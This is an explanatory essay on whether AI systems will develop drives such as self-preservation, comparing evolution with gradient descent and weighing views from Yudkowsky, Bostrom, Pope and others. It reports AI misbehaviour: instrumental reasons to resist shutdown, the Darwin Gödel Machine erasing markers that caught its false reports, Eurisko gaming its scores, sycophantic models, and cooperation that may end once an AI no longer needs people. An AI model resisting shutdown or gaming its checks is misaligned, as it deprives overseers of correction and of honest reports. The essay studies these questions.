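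The formula also depends on what counts as an alternative. Many things can still happen in the world after a shutdown, so the case for staying on rests on the AI's ability to choose among outcomes. If the AI would have no more influence over events when on than when off, each option is a single gamble, *n* is 1 and the odds are even. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a critique by the philosopher Gallow, who also concluded that we should give no better than even odds to an agent's choices promoting its own survival. The paper tries to avoid this difficulty by starting from premises about an AI's persistence instead of random goals. That removes one questionable assumption, but the conclusion then applies only to systems that satisfy the premises.

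In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) found some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. He doubted that it predicts much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. An AI might have to choose between money and access to a laboratory, and which is worth more depends on its goals. Tarsney thought the theory was more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The formula suggests the same, since such an agent could choose among a huge number of outcomes.

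David Thorstad argued in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems, including Turner's, establish a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to show that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence. Resources can be useful to an AI even if taking them from people by force would be unwise, especially when it could earn them or do without. Maarten Boudry objected in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the whole argument relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

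These criticisms weaken the prediction that AI will try to take over, but they don't refute Omohundro's basic point. An AI that plans for a long-lasting goal and can influence what happens has a reason to keep running, unless something in its goals favours stopping. How much it will do to keep running depends on the goal, the risks and the alternatives.

### Whether a real machine could plan like this

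Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees with Yudkowsky about evolved drives. Living things die unless they constantly take in food and repair themselves, and natural selection gave them a drive to do so. A language model does nothing to keep its electricity running, because data centre staff do that. But Heylighen rejects instrumental convergence, arguing that no machine could carry out the necessary planning.

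His objection is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding what is relevant without examining everything. In chess, he counts about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has far more to consider. An AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and sunspots. If it replaced its wooden beams with metal ones to stop the termites, it would then have to deal with rust.

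Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen. Computers play it better than any human while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. They use heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as keeping valuable pieces and keeping them mobile. A chess program can protect its queen without calculating how it will use the queen later. It pursues this instrumental goal because it can't calculate to the end of the game. If it could, it would play the best sequence and wouldn't need a general policy of keeping useful pieces. Limited computing power is therefore, to some extent, a reason to expect instrumental goals.

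An AI doesn't need a complete list of obstacles either. People save money without listing every emergency they might face, and the coffee robot has to think of only one obstacle, the person who might switch it off.

Heylighen has a better argument, based on how language models work. They avoid the explosion of possibilities by choosing continuations that would be plausible in human writing, so human values influence each step of a plan. He thinks a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material. Theorems about perfectly optimal agents are therefore a poor guide to such systems. But people in human writing also build up savings, cultivate influence and hang on to their jobs, so these steps are plausible continuations too. Heylighen himself imagines an AI that tries to keep a user from being fired by looking for material to blackmail the boss with,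 and he relies on further training to prevent this. An AI could therefore learn to pursue the usual means to an end by imitating people, and researchers have begun to test language models for this.

### Telling a need from an appetite

Suppose one AI traffic controller has an instinct to hoard memory, and another's only goal is to keep traffic flowing. Only the second will give up memory chips it no longer needs. An engineer can also influence the second by changing its goal or making its methods less worthwhile. To influence the first, the engineer would have to find and alter the instinct.

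The controller without the instinct may be no more modest than the one with it. Yudkowsky pointed out that human selfishness has limits, because our ancestors often suffered if they became a threat to their group, and other instincts keep it in check. An instrumental goal is limited only by the final goal it serves and by the resources needed to pursue it. Bostrom thought that many agents would not find it worthwhile to gather more resources, but that this would change for an agent that had no rivals and could build self-copying spacecraft with few resources. Such an agent might colonise much of the universe without being greedy.

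LeCun assumed that a robot's reason to stay on would end with its task: "Once the robot has brought you coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears." Bostrom had already described how this could fail, using an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely sure that it counted correctly. Suppose it is 99.9% sure, and that one recount would raise this to 99.99% and a second to 99.999%. If recounting carries no penalty and the AI has nothing better to do, it will keep counting forever and hold on to whatever resources it needs for that. Now suppose each recount subtracts 0.01% of the value of the whole task. The first recount is worthwhile because it adds 0.09 percentage points of certainty. The second adds only 0.009, which is less than the penalty, so the AI stops. LeCun is right about machines for which continuing carries a penalty, and designers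 have to make sure there is one.

The same reasoning applies to good behaviour. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that cooperation with rough equals is a "convergent subgoal", useful even to an AI that wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminate humanity. Friendship that continues when it is no longer useful is not convergent, and he thought programmers would have to build it in deliberately. Humans have it by instinct, at least towards their friends. An AI that cooperates only as a means may stop once it is powerful enough to do without us, and tests run while it still needs us would not reveal this.

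## Cost and engineering: is evolution the only way to build AI?

An AI produced by evolution instead of design might acquire drives as animals did, so it matters whether evolution is the only way to build one. The people who argued with Yudkowsky believed it was. Two weaker claims are easy to confuse with theirs. One is that evolution is the fastest way to build an AI. If so, developers willing to take longer could still avoid it. The other is that evolution's success on Earth shows only that intelligence can be produced, which would leave engineers free to use any method that works.

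### Who made which claim

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis came closest to the view that only evolution would work. He thought that brains were too complicated for people to design. Evolution avoids this problem because the experimenter only has to score what a circuit does, not understand how it works. In the 1990s, at a research laboratory in Kyoto, de Garis used special hardware to evolve small neural networks. He planned to connect thousands of them into an artificial brain that would control a robot kitten, but the robot never got one.

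De Garis had a good argument against designing a mind by hand, but it supports any method that searches automatically and scores the results, not just evolution.

In the 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that engineers could expect to produce intelligence because it had evolved in several kinds of animal, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more formal version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that since evolution produced human-level intelligence without having any intelligence of its own, people should be able to produce it too. Neither argument requires engineers to copy evolution. Both would be much weaker if engineers had to, since natural selection took hundreds of millions of years.

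The computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, was closer to the objectors' view. An "AI-GA", or AI-generating algorithm, is a fairly simple program that would produce a general AI from scratch. It would have to discover automatically a neural network's structure, its learning rule, and the tasks it learns from. In what Clune called the manual approach, researchers instead invent dozens of components and then try to assemble them. He thought the automatic approach was more likely to succeed first, though he was very unsure. He also wrote that it "is the only approach that we are certain can work", because it had already worked on Earth.

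This shows only that at least one method works, so it doesn't imply that evolution is the only one. Clune also said that the automatic search did not have to be evolutionary and could use other learning algorithms.

### Turing's experimenter

Before any of these writers, Turing (1950) compared building a mind with evolving one, in the paper that introduced the imitation game, now known as the Turing test. He guessed that a program able to play the game well would need about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate would need fifty years even if they threw nothing away, and he wanted a quicker method.

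Turing suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then teaching it. The first attempt would probably learn badly, so the experimenter would change the program, teach the new version and see whether it did better. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the program's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

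But Turing expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution, since "the survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages." An experimenter can also look for the cause of a failure. If a child machine gets long sums wrong because it runs out of memory, the experimenter can add more, whereas random mutation would produce many useless changes first. Turing still wanted some randomness in the learning itself, because a random search works well when there are many acceptable solutions.

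Turing also expected that a machine's teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it, so de Garis's worry about understanding applies to teaching as much as to breeding. Turing did not think this lack of understanding prevented success.

### What a blind attempt costs

In 2001 Yudkowsky described natural evolution as the limiting case of design-and-test, the cycle in which an engineer proposes a change, tests it and keeps it if it helps. In evolution, no intelligence goes into the proposals, because mutations are random. Evolution also has to test complete organisms, so it cannot try ten livers in the same body and keep the best, as an engineer could with ten pumps in the same machine.

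He then asked how an AI with limited computing power should divide it between thinking and testing. Suppose it has 1,000 units and each test takes 10. It could use 990 units to think up a single change and 10 to test it. With the same budget, it could also try ten changes with 90 units of thought each, fifty with 10 units each, or a hundred with no thought.

Yudkowsky left the answer open, but it is easy to calculate what each plan needs. If each change succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* changes succeeds is

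1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Say that the single well-considered change works half the time. The other plans match it at these success rates:

| Plan | Thought per change | Cost of each test | Success rate needed per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change | 990 | 10 | 50% |
| Ten changes | 90 | 10 | 6.7% |
| Fifty changes | 10 | 10 | 1.4% |
| A hundred blind changes | 0 | 10 | 0.7% |

A blind change therefore needs to succeed only about once in 145 attempts. That rate may be realistic for a short sorting routine that nobody has optimised, but it would be very surprising for random edits to a large program with many interdependent parts, where most edits break something.

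The resources needed for each test matter just as much. If a test uses only 0.01 units, the AI can make 100,000 blind attempts, and a success rate of about seven in a million is enough. Random variation can be worthwhile for small components because testing them takes few resources. Testing a complete AI on a full set of practical problems takes a lot of resources, so it makes little sense to do it for a change that nobody has thought about.

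The formula overstates the value of thinking because it treats the attempts as independent. Ten ideas from the same mind tend to resemble one another and can all fail for the same reason, while random changes don't share a designer's habits. Yudkowsky accepted that human designs may be limited in this way, and that billions of blind mutations sometimes work better than a few dozen human revisions. He thought the comparison had never been fair, because no human has the patience to make a billion revisions.

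He concluded that controlled evolution is a tool for "infant AIs", which are not yet clever enough to make good guesses. He found it hard to imagine a mature AI using it for anything bigger than a sorting routine.

He also considered what would happen if he was wrong and only a tournament between whole AIs could take them beyond human intelligence. An AI would already exist by then, and it could run the tournament with its programmers. In his example, it receives a thousand new processors, puts a hundred copies of itself on ten processors each, and breeds the next round from the best twelve. The copies compete because they expect the winner to be better at achieving the goals they all share. The original AI could also screen the mutations for harmful effects before anyone ran them. Unlike animal evolution, the tournament would start from a mind whose goals people had chosen.

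### The computing bill for evolution

The strongest practical argument against evolving an AI from nothing is the amount of computation. In a 2020 draft report that used biology to forecast AI, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated what it would take to repeat evolution from the first neurons to human beings. Most animals with nervous systems are tiny, so she took about 10²¹ of them alive at any time, each with a nervous system doing roughly the work of 10⁴ computer operations a second, as a nematode worm's might. Neurons have existed for about a billion years, which is on the order of 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is

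10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

Training a leading language model takes far less computation. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the announcement, adds that this includes the later stages of training.

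The ratio is 10⁴¹ / 10²⁶ = 10¹⁵, or a million billion. A computer that could train one of these models in three months would take 250 trillion years to repeat evolution. Computers would have to double in speed about fifty times to make up the difference, which would take a century at one doubling every two years. In 2012 the researchers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom also concluded that matching evolution's computation would take more than a century at the pace of Moore's law, the steady doubling in the number of components on a chip.

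The estimate for language models could be too low for two reasons. In a reply to backslashN, commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models took more than 10²⁶ operations, perhaps three times as many. A single training run is also only part of the computation, because developers run many experiments and discard many failures before they get a good model. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But even if the experiments and failures needed a thousand times as much computation as the final run, evolution would still need a trillion times more. The ratio may also grow if algorithms keep improving. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credited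 the models' low training costs to rapid progress in algorithms.

The figure for evolution is much less certain. A simple computer model of a neuron takes a few thousand operations a second and an electrically realistic one takes about a million, so the choice of model alone can change the total several hundredfold. Cotra's total also leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment. Animals evolved in a physical world that already had weather, food and enemies, and an experimenter would have to simulate one.

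Clune considered the environments the hardest part of his own programme. He pointed out that programs that play Go against themselves become superb at Go but will never learn to drive or write poetry that way. Testing directly for intelligence doesn't solve the problem. In an example he borrowed from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, someone tries to breed human intelligence by giving bacteria IQ tests. Every bacterium scores zero, so the breeder can't use the scores to choose between them.

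Much of natural evolution was irrelevant to intelligence. Someone evolving an AI could leave out the selection for teeth, camouflage and resistance to parasites, but nobody knows how much computation this would save. To bring the total down to the amount used to train a Claude model, they would need five separate ways to cut it by a factor of a thousand.

Yudkowsky's guess in 2001 was far lower than Cotra's. He wrote that a simple tournament of chess-playing AIs might produce a superintelligence if it ran at about 10²⁵ operations a second. At that speed, Cotra's total would take more than 300 million years. To finish within one year, the process could use at most about 3 × 10³² operations. Even this optimistic figure is three million times what Kaplan gave for most of the 2026 models.

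The comparison leaves out some of the computation behind language models. They learn from text written by people, whose brains evolved, and the 10²⁶ operations don't include the computation needed to evolve those brains. So the figures show that people living now can build an AI without repeating evolution, but not that intelligence could have appeared in a world without it.

### Whether Earth was lucky

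Cotra's total covers only the operations in a single evolutionary history that succeeded. If most planets like the early Earth never produce anything as intelligent as humans, a breeder should expect many failures before a success. For example, if one such planet in a billion succeeds, the expected computation rises from 10⁴¹ to 10⁵⁰ operations.

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't show how likely it was to evolve. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) explains that only intelligent beings can ask how often intelligence evolves, and they will always find that it evolved on their own planet. They would find this whether intelligence evolves on one planet in a billion or on half of them. Similarly, someone who interviews only lottery winners can't work out the odds of winning from the fact that everyone they interviewed won.

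Other animals provide better evidence than humans of how easily intelligence evolves, because we could be here to ask the question even if octopuses were not clever. In a set of slides, Shulman noted that octopuses, crows and elephants all descend from a flatworm-like ancestor, which suggests that their level of intelligence is fairly easy to evolve from there. He saw three possible explanations. Human-level intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve. The step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be the hard one. Or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible nervous system. In that case, we would find ourselves on a planet with such an ancestor, however rare, because the others would have no observers.

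Philosophers also disagree about how to reason in such cases. Some hold that our existence favours theories on which there are many observers, which would restore some of the evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The strength of the evolutionary argument therefore depends partly on a philosophical question unrelated to AI.

Intelligence may have evolved on Earth only by luck. That possibility weakens Moravec's and Chalmers's argument that engineers can create intelligence because evolution did. It doesn't support the claim that engineers have to use evolution, since it suggests that evolving intelligence would take even more computation.

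### How the 2001 forecast turned out

Yudkowsky was right that building an AI would not require evolution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 managed software tasks that take people about 12 hours. People chose the network's structure and its training, and gradient descent set its weights. Nobody bred a population of whole AIs and let the best ones reproduce. Whether gradient descent itself counts as evolution is a separate question. The objectors claimed that only evolution could work, so one counterexample refutes them.

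He was wrong about what would work instead, since none of the leading AI systems came from a project to hand-code a mind. Clune was closer in 2019 when he wrote that we would probably never know how to program a generally intelligent agent directly, citing the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to write vision programs by hand, then hand-designed only the features, such as detectors for edges and textures, and let a program learn how to combine them. From about 2012, networks that learned the whole task from examples did better than either approach. Language models followed the same pattern, although humans still designed much of the machinery that Clune had hoped to find automatically.

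Evolutionary search is still used, in a form that Yudkowsky partly foresaw. He wrote that a fast enough mind could run "a real evolutionary tournament with atomically intelligent mutations", in which thought goes into every change. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, works much like this. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores the results automatically. The system then gives a language model some of the best versions so far and asks it to suggest an edit. It runs and scores the edited program, adds it to the collection if it does well, and repeats the process.

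AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the best general method, from 1969, needed 49. It also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Computers can test solutions to both problems automatically and repeatedly. In Yudkowsky's example, such testing favours plans with many changes and moderate thought about each.

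The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues introduced in the same year, applies the method to an AI agent's own program. The agent uses a language model to write code, and its program determines how it reads files, makes edits and checks its work. The system repeatedly picks an agent from its archive, has it modify its own program and tests the new version on programming problems. The agent went from fixing 20% of the bugs in one set of real software bugs to fixing 50%. An entire agent is much larger than a sorting routine, so Yudkowsky underestimated how useful evolutionary search would be to a capable AI. But the evolution changed only the program around the language model, which stayed the same.

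These systems can also learn to cheat on the test. In one experiment, researchers wanted to stop the Darwin Gödel Machine from falsely reporting that it had run tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect the false reports. In 2001, Yudkowsky described an earlier example from Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat. In the early 1980s, Eurisko searched for useful rules of thumb and scored each one's worth. One rule reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Lenat eventually moved part of the program where the rules could not change it.

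### How close AI has come to improving itself

Yudkowsky's alternative to evolution was a seed AI, which would improve its own code. The nearest thing today is the work that language models do on their successors. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its programs. In a standard test, the company gives a model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

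Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, and the computing cost about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and how to score it. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

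Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with humans supervising. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so its accuracy depends on their judgement.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026), an outside organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Most of the evidence that METR found most informative is secret because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers.

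In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested another explanation. OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when the company began training them to reason at length by trial and reward. Anthropic's models sped up about a year later, perhaps because the company adopted the same method later. If so, the doubling is weak evidence of how much AI contributes to research. Some researchers are more dismissive, including the computer scientist Mark Riedl, whom Scientific American quotes as writing that the big AI companies were jumping on a self-improvement "hype train".

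Claude mostly improves the programs and experiments used to train the next model. It does not rewrite its own reasoning, so even by Anthropic's figures it is not yet a seed AI.

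## Is training a neural network a kind of evolution?

Nobody writes a language model's behaviour by hand. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the code that people write only adjusts the network's numbers, so any drives would have to come from training. People who expect AI to have drives can therefore revive the old objection by arguing that training is a form of evolution, because it keeps whatever works, and could produce drives in the same way.

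### Three ways to adjust one number

Suppose a network has a single number, or weight, *w*, and its error is (*w* − 3)². The best value is 3, and *w* starts at 1, where the error is 4.

Gradient descent calculates the slope of the error, 2(*w* − 3), which is −4 at the start. With a step size of 0.1, *w* rises by 0.4 to 1.4, and the error falls to 2.56.

Random mutation raises *w* more slowly. Each attempt adds a random amount to *w*, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the change is kept only if the error does not rise. Only increases reduce the error, so about half of the mutations are kept. On average, *w* rises by 0.1/√(2π), or about 0.04, per attempt, so reaching 1.4 takes about ten attempts.

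In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved that mutating any neural network's weights and rejecting the failures moves the weights, on average, in the same direction as gradient descent, with some random jitter, as long as the mutations are small. The proof applies even to a single network with no population. It doesn't cover more elaborate schemes, such as those in which the network's layout also mutates.

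Evolution strategies are a third method. They test many randomly altered copies of a network and then combine the results. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the rule as

*θ*(new) = *θ*(old) + *α* × (1/*N*) × Σ *r*ₙ*ε*ₙ

where *θ* stands for all the weights, *N* is the number of copies, *ε*ₙ is the random change in copy *n*, *r*ₙ is how far that copy scored above or below the average, and *α* is a step size. In the example, take one copy at 0.9 and another at 1.1. Their errors are 4.41 and 3.61, a drop of 0.80 over a distance of 0.2, which gives a slope of −4. A step size of 0.1 times the slope takes *w* to 1.4 again.

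The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, covered natural selection and most learning algorithms with one equation:

change = **Mf** + **b** + *ξ*

Here **f** is usually the slope of performance, **M** rescales the step, **b** covers additions such as momentum, and *ξ* is noise. **M** measures how much the population varies in natural selection, and is constant in simple gradient descent. Frank describes the equation as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so it can't predict what any of these processes will produce.

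The objectors are therefore right that training and evolution are mathematically related. But the equation does not specify what counts as performance. For a squirrel, performance is the number of offspring. For a language model in its first stage of training, performance is how well the model predicts text.

### What the score rewards

| | Natural selection | Evolution strategies | Gradient descent |
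|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and the reshuffling of genes | Random changes to the weights | None needed, because the slope gives the direction |
| What counts as success | Leaving offspring | A score that people choose | An error or reward that people choose |
| What happens to failures | They leave few or no descendants | Their low scores steer the next version away from them | There are no rival versions |
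| Does the learner's own survival count? | Yes | Only if the task rewards it | Only if the task rewards it |

Evolution strategies let researchers change how a network is trained without changing the score it is trained to improve. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) used them to train a small language model from scratch, with up to 1,048,576 altered copies per step. Its error on new text was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by gradient descent. This shows that random variation can do the same job, but not that it works better, because the two networks had different designs. The team also proved that if the random changes are small enough, the updates approach those of gradient descent as the network grows.

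There is no more reason to expect a drive for rank or revenge in the model trained by random variation than in the other model. Both were scored on how well they predicted the next piece of text, and neither was rewarded for winning fights.

The method can still affect what a network learns. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens the choices that earned a reward. In one task, the model had to reach a target number by arithmetic, for example making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a model with three billion weights from 10% to 60.5%, using only 30 copies at a time. Reinforcement learning's best result was 32.5%.

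The team then rewarded another model only for giving answers of about the right length, which was short. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced a few nonsensical symbols instead of words. Evolution strategies never did, perhaps because they favour weights that still score well after small changes, and a trick that needs very precise weights scores badly in most of the altered copies. Penalising changes from the original model also stopped reinforcement learning from producing the symbols. This experiment was about exploiting a reward, and it didn't test for lasting motives. But it doesn't support the idea that evolution produces unwanted behaviour because its variation is random.

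### Whether survival counts

Natural selection favours staying alive because animals that die stop reproducing. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) argued that AI development has no such pressure by default. Gradient descent selects weights that reduce error, and researchers select network designs and training procedures that produce useful systems. For example, a model that gives "Paris" a high probability gets the same error whether or not it would resist deletion.

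Drexler compared this to breeding domestic animals, which people select for usefulness. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry took up his argument and contrasted a language model with a moth whose wings mimic something else. Genes for the mimicry spread if it fools predators, but a deployed model's future copying does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. (Competition between AI companies might change that.)

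This is a good argument against expecting selfish motives, but a drive doesn't have to benefit whoever has it. Dogs bred to herd sheep sometimes try to herd children, which helps neither the dog nor the children. Domesticated animals can therefore still have persistent and inconvenient urges. However, breeders started with wolves, which already had many drives to modify, while training starts with a network of random numbers.

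Survival can also affect the score when a system has to keep running to finish its task. Suppose developers train the coffee robot by rewarding deliveries, and in some trials a person switches it off on the way. The robot gets no reward in those trials, so training strengthens any behaviour that happened to keep it running. Drexler accepts that reinforcement learning can produce self-preserving behaviour. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on particular conditions, which developers can change.

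*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes a project in which survival is the only test. A team led by a researcher named Walsman lets simple programs with small neural networks evolve in a simulated grid. The programs change only by mutation, with no objective and no learning signal. It would not be surprising if such a program evolved a strong tendency to stay alive. Training a language model has much less in common with this experiment than the word "selection" suggests.

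### The squirrel's urge to hoard

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training will produce drives anyway, though strange ones. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they explain this with squirrels. Those that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter. A clever enough squirrel could work out that it would need food in winter to survive and breed. But squirrels had to get through the winter long before any of them could reason like that, so selection favored an urge to hide nuts, which they follow without knowing what it is for. The urge is a proxy, something that correlated with reproductive success in the past. It is also rather crude, since a few studies suggest that squirrels recover fewer than 30% of the nuts they hide.

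They argue that gradient descent likewise strengthens whatever most easily improves behaviour at the time, "even if that winds up building unintended drives into the machine." They give the present-day example of flattery, which training often rewarded in language models. Some models kept flattering users even when those users were losing touch with reality, whereas a model that used praise only to help people would have stopped.

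Another explanation they give is that the training signal doesn't distinguish between helping people and getting their approval. A model that had learned to seek approval would flatter users to get it, without having an urge to flatter. Excessive flattery is evidence that training went wrong, but we can't tell from it whether the model learned an urge to flatter or learned to seek approval.

In 2001, Yudkowsky used the idea that reflexes evolve before reasons to explain why humans have an instinct to hit back and a designed AI would not. By much the same reasoning, he and Soares now think that an AI trained by gradient descent will probably go through a squirrel-like stage of its own and may keep some of the resulting urges.

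*Human Values Are Contingent* still considers a neural network unlikely to develop human drives. It suggests that people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe because our ancestors predicted one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. A network can't take this shortcut because it doesn't start with a humanlike brain. The paper compares expecting a network to have human feelings to expecting a robot arm to contain blood.

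*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page on the site, adds an argument about storage. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far too little for instructions on how to look like a good friend in every situation. Genes that make someone a real friend achieve the same result in much less space. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is more than a thousand times the size of the genome, so the model can store what a friend would say in a vast number of conversations without becoming a friend itself.

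But this also weakens the case for squirrel-like urges. A network with room for so many patterns needs a crude urge less than a squirrel does, and could learn separately when people like flattery and when they don't. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that gradient descent still has some bias towards simple solutions. The case for such urges depends heavily on how strong that bias is, and we can't determine that by comparing networks with animals.

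The order of events is different too. Squirrels had the urge before they had any idea of winter, whereas a language model learns from an enormous amount of text before developers start rewarding it for being helpful. The forum post *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* points out that such models can already recognise, for example, that a user is expressing an irrational belief, and that training can link this recognition to a gentle correction. The post also concedes that a model can understand what its developers want without acting on it.

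### Pope's objection

The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison with evolution altogether. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) is mainly about a predicted moment when AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and methods of controlling it fail, but part of it concerns motives. Pope describes evolution as a process with a second process, learning, inside it. Genes set up a brain, which then learns for a lifetime, making about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years if it makes two a second. Death wipes out what the brain learned, except for what culture passes on, and selection then changes the genes slightly. Gradient descent keeps changing the same network, without an inner learner that developers delete after every step.

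The best-known example of evolution going wrong is the human taste for junk food, which Yudkowsky and Soares also use. People usually take it to show that evolution trained humans in one environment and they then misbehaved in another. Pope replies that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs. People who love ice cream grew up with it, he says, and their brains learned to want it because eating it was rewarding. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he also argued that evolution could not penalise a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, while developers can penalise bad behaviour when they see it.

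If Pope is right, the closest human parallel to training a network is the learning a person does during their lifetime. But learning also gives people motives that nobody intended. Children whose parents reward them for good marks may come to care more about marks than about the subject. Pope's argument removes one reason to expect an extreme mismatch between what developers reward and what an AI wants, but smaller mismatches are still quite possible.

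Pope also concluded that we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting how AI will develop. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons, because we can nearly always find a specific mechanism behind a past event that doesn't apply directly to AI. The objection seems fair, but experiments on networks are better evidence than either side's analogy.

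### A network that hoarded keys

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can give a network an unintended goal. In one experiment, a network explored mazes containing keys and locked chests. It was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key, but not for collecting keys. Keys were scarce during training, so picking them up was always useful. When the researchers then tested the network in mazes with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys even when it already had enough for all the remaining chests.

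If the network had collected keys only as a means to something else, it would have stopped once it had enough. Collecting them had become something like a very simple drive for possessions, even though the system had no ancestors or rivals. The network also learned nothing further during the test, so it could not discover that spare keys were useless.

In another of their experiments, a character in a video game had to reach a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the character often ran past it to the end. Putting the coin somewhere else in 2% of the training levels made this much less common. That supports Pope's view that developers can correct such faults, although here the researchers knew what to look for. Switching to evolution strategies alone would not have solved the problem, because in the original training levels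 a network that headed for the far end scored exactly as well as one that headed for the coin.

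## What controlled evolution would need to reproduce a particular instinct

Suppose that someone ignores the cost and breeds an AI anyway. What the resulting AI wants will depend on the fitness test.

### A program bred to win at chess

Take a chess tournament in which the breeder copies the winners. People often assume that any such process would give the AI an instinct for self-preservation and a wish to reproduce, but Yudkowsky expected neither. Pawns are in danger in every game, and programs that lose them carelessly lose more games, so the AI would evolve an instinct to protect its pawns. But no move on the board threatens the part of the program that reads its memory. A program that would defend this part gets the same score as one that wouldn't. (A clever enough AI might still protect its memory in order to go on winning, but only as a means.)

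A goal of reproducing would give a program no advantage either. Suppose one program's goal is to win, while another's is to have descendants, and it infers that it must win to have them. Both play the same moves, but the second needs an extra step of reasoning to choose them. A mutation that removes this step makes the program slightly more efficient, so after enough generations only the goal of winning is left.

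Good motives would disappear in the same way. An AI that at first played chess to help its makers would end up just playing chess. Yudkowsky concluded that blind evolution eventually removes any sensitivity to context that the test doesn't measure. To preserve that sensitivity, the breeder would have to add situations where it matters, such as games that a program should abandon because someone urgently needs the computer.

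Small changes to the test can also create new instincts. If the programs could corrupt one another's memory during a match, those that protected their memory, and not only their pawns, would win more often. A breeder who overlooked this loophole would be selecting for self-defence by accident.

### Four people who want to be chief

Yudkowsky's most detailed example of what it would take to reproduce an instinct is the human tendency to believe flattering things about oneself. He imagined four equally able people who each want to be chief of a tribe, twenty thousand years ago. The first says openly that he wants the perks. The second wants to serve the tribe and expects to do as well as anyone else. The third also wants to serve, and honestly but wrongly believes that he would do far better than the others. The fourth wants the perks but lies, saying that she would do best.

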